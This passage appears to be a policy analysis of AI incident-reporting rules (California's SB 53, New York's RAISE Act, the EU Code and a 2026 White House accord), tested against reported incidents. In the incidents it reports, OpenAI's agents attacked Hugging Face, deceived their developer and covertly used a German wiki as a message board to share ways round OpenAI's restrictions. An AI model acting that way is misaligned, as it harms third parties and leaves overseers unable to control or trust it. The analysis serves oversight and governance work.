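SB 53 also bars companies from punishing some employees who report concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority. The protection covers staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe their employer poses a specific and substantial danger or has broken the law. Officials could therefore learn of a problem that the company had decided not to report, but only if an employee came forward.

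### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

The companies promised four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk that a model hacks into other systems without permission. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies already followed several of these practices.

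The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. It also had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, as described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

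Neither Mascellino's nor Deutscher's account of the accord mentions a duty to notify the government or the public of a dangerous capability. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's board. If an auditor found that a model could shut down a power grid, the company could keep the accord's promises by telling its directors and fixing its controls, without telling the grid's operators.

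The accord could still make voluntary warnings more likely, because directors who receive an alarming report may not want to be responsible for hiding it. The accord also gives officials regular contact with the companies. But these effects depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company that delayed bad news would risk only embarrassment.

### What is known about compliance

Almost nothing is public about the reports California has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the duty to submit summaries of internal risk, but there seems to be no public record of whether any company has done so. From 1 January 2027, the law requires an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed. That report need not cover the summaries, so it may not show whether companies submit them on time.

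At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a state official at Cal OES, said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena examined the attack before the hearing and found it unclear whether the law applied. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injuries or catastrophic damage, and the attack injured nobody. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents arguably did deceive OpenAI, and the test was not designed to make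 them attack a real company, but it was hard to show that the attack met the condition on catastrophic risk.

Such a definition also makes it harder to say when the 15 days begin. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and only later understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies. A company in that position could argue that it discovered the reportable incident later than the break-in.

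In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, but that the group found no sign of the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that, in its view, OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The dispute shows how much enforcement depends on wording that the company chooses.

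Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. No penalty under SB 53 seems to be public. There can be no reports or fines under New York's RAISE Act yet.

On 4 November 2025, the European Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form shows only what a company should submit. The AI Office receives Model Reports and incident reports confidentially, so outsiders can't use them to judge how many companies comply or how carefully officials read them.

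### What the rules would have required for the German website

OpenAI's agents began using a German wiki as an unauthorised message board in May 2026, and Reuters revealed it on 4 September. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Reuters' anonymous sources said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Every deadline depends on the exact date they learned of it, so the table assumes 7 August, four weeks before the story.

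| Rule | Was a report required? | Deadline, assuming discovery on 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident report | Probably not | 22 August |
| SB 53 summary of internal risk | Only if OpenAI had assessed the episode as part of a catastrophic risk | About 7 November at the latest, on a three-month schedule |
| RAISE Act | No, not yet in force | 10 August, if it had been |
| EU Code, as a cybersecurity breach | Arguable | 12 August |
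| EU Code, as serious harm to property | Less likely | 22 August |
| White House Accord | No, not yet signed | None |

The best argument that SB 53 required a report is that the agents shared ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions, which could count as deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. But OpenAI could reply that the agents' edits to a small programming site did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Mission Local concluded that the law did not cover the episode. The RAISE Act defines an incident in the same way, so it would probably have led to the same answer, only sooner.

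The EU rules come closer. If the episode was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI should have reported it to the AI Office by 12 August, 23 days before the public found out. However, the wiki accepted edits from its community, so OpenAI could argue that the agents had not broken in. The attack on Hugging Face is a much clearer case, because the Code explicitly includes cyberattacks among the breaches companies must report within five days.

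The AI Office might also have learned of the German episode through the Model Report on Astra. When signatories identify a new model's risks, they must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. If OpenAI knew about the website and regarded the models as similar, it should have taken the episode into account before it put Astra on the European market. The public and the people who ran the wiki would still not have learned of the episode this way.

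The accord would have made little difference even if the companies had signed it earlier. It would have required OpenAI's internal team to check why the company's controls had failed and the board committee to make sure the company fixed them, but no outside authority would have received a report.

### Plans for stronger rules

OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, though it opposed a stricter bill in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed the 2024 bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The 2024 bill would also have required yearly outside audits. METR and Redwood Research could examine that attack only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to judge how well the company had investigated or fixed the failures.

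*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53 as a first step. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law lets them choose how to manage risks but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. That evidence can help legislators write better rules. The argument is reasonable for a young technology, but it works only if the important evidence reaches the state, and the events of summer 2026 showed that companies didn't have to give the state much of that evidence.

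Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that change what officials know about the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. Such events could include unexpected signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity, and failures of a company's safety measures. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. They would also give officials power to investigate and to share reports with those able to respond. A broad rule could overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports, but officials could narrow it as they learned which events mattered.

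In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California recommends going further, with broader incident reporting, safety standards set by the government, and independent testing during training and development as well as at release. Officials could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If testers had to report their findings to someone outside the company, testing during training could alert outsiders to a capability well before a system card does. These recommendations are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.
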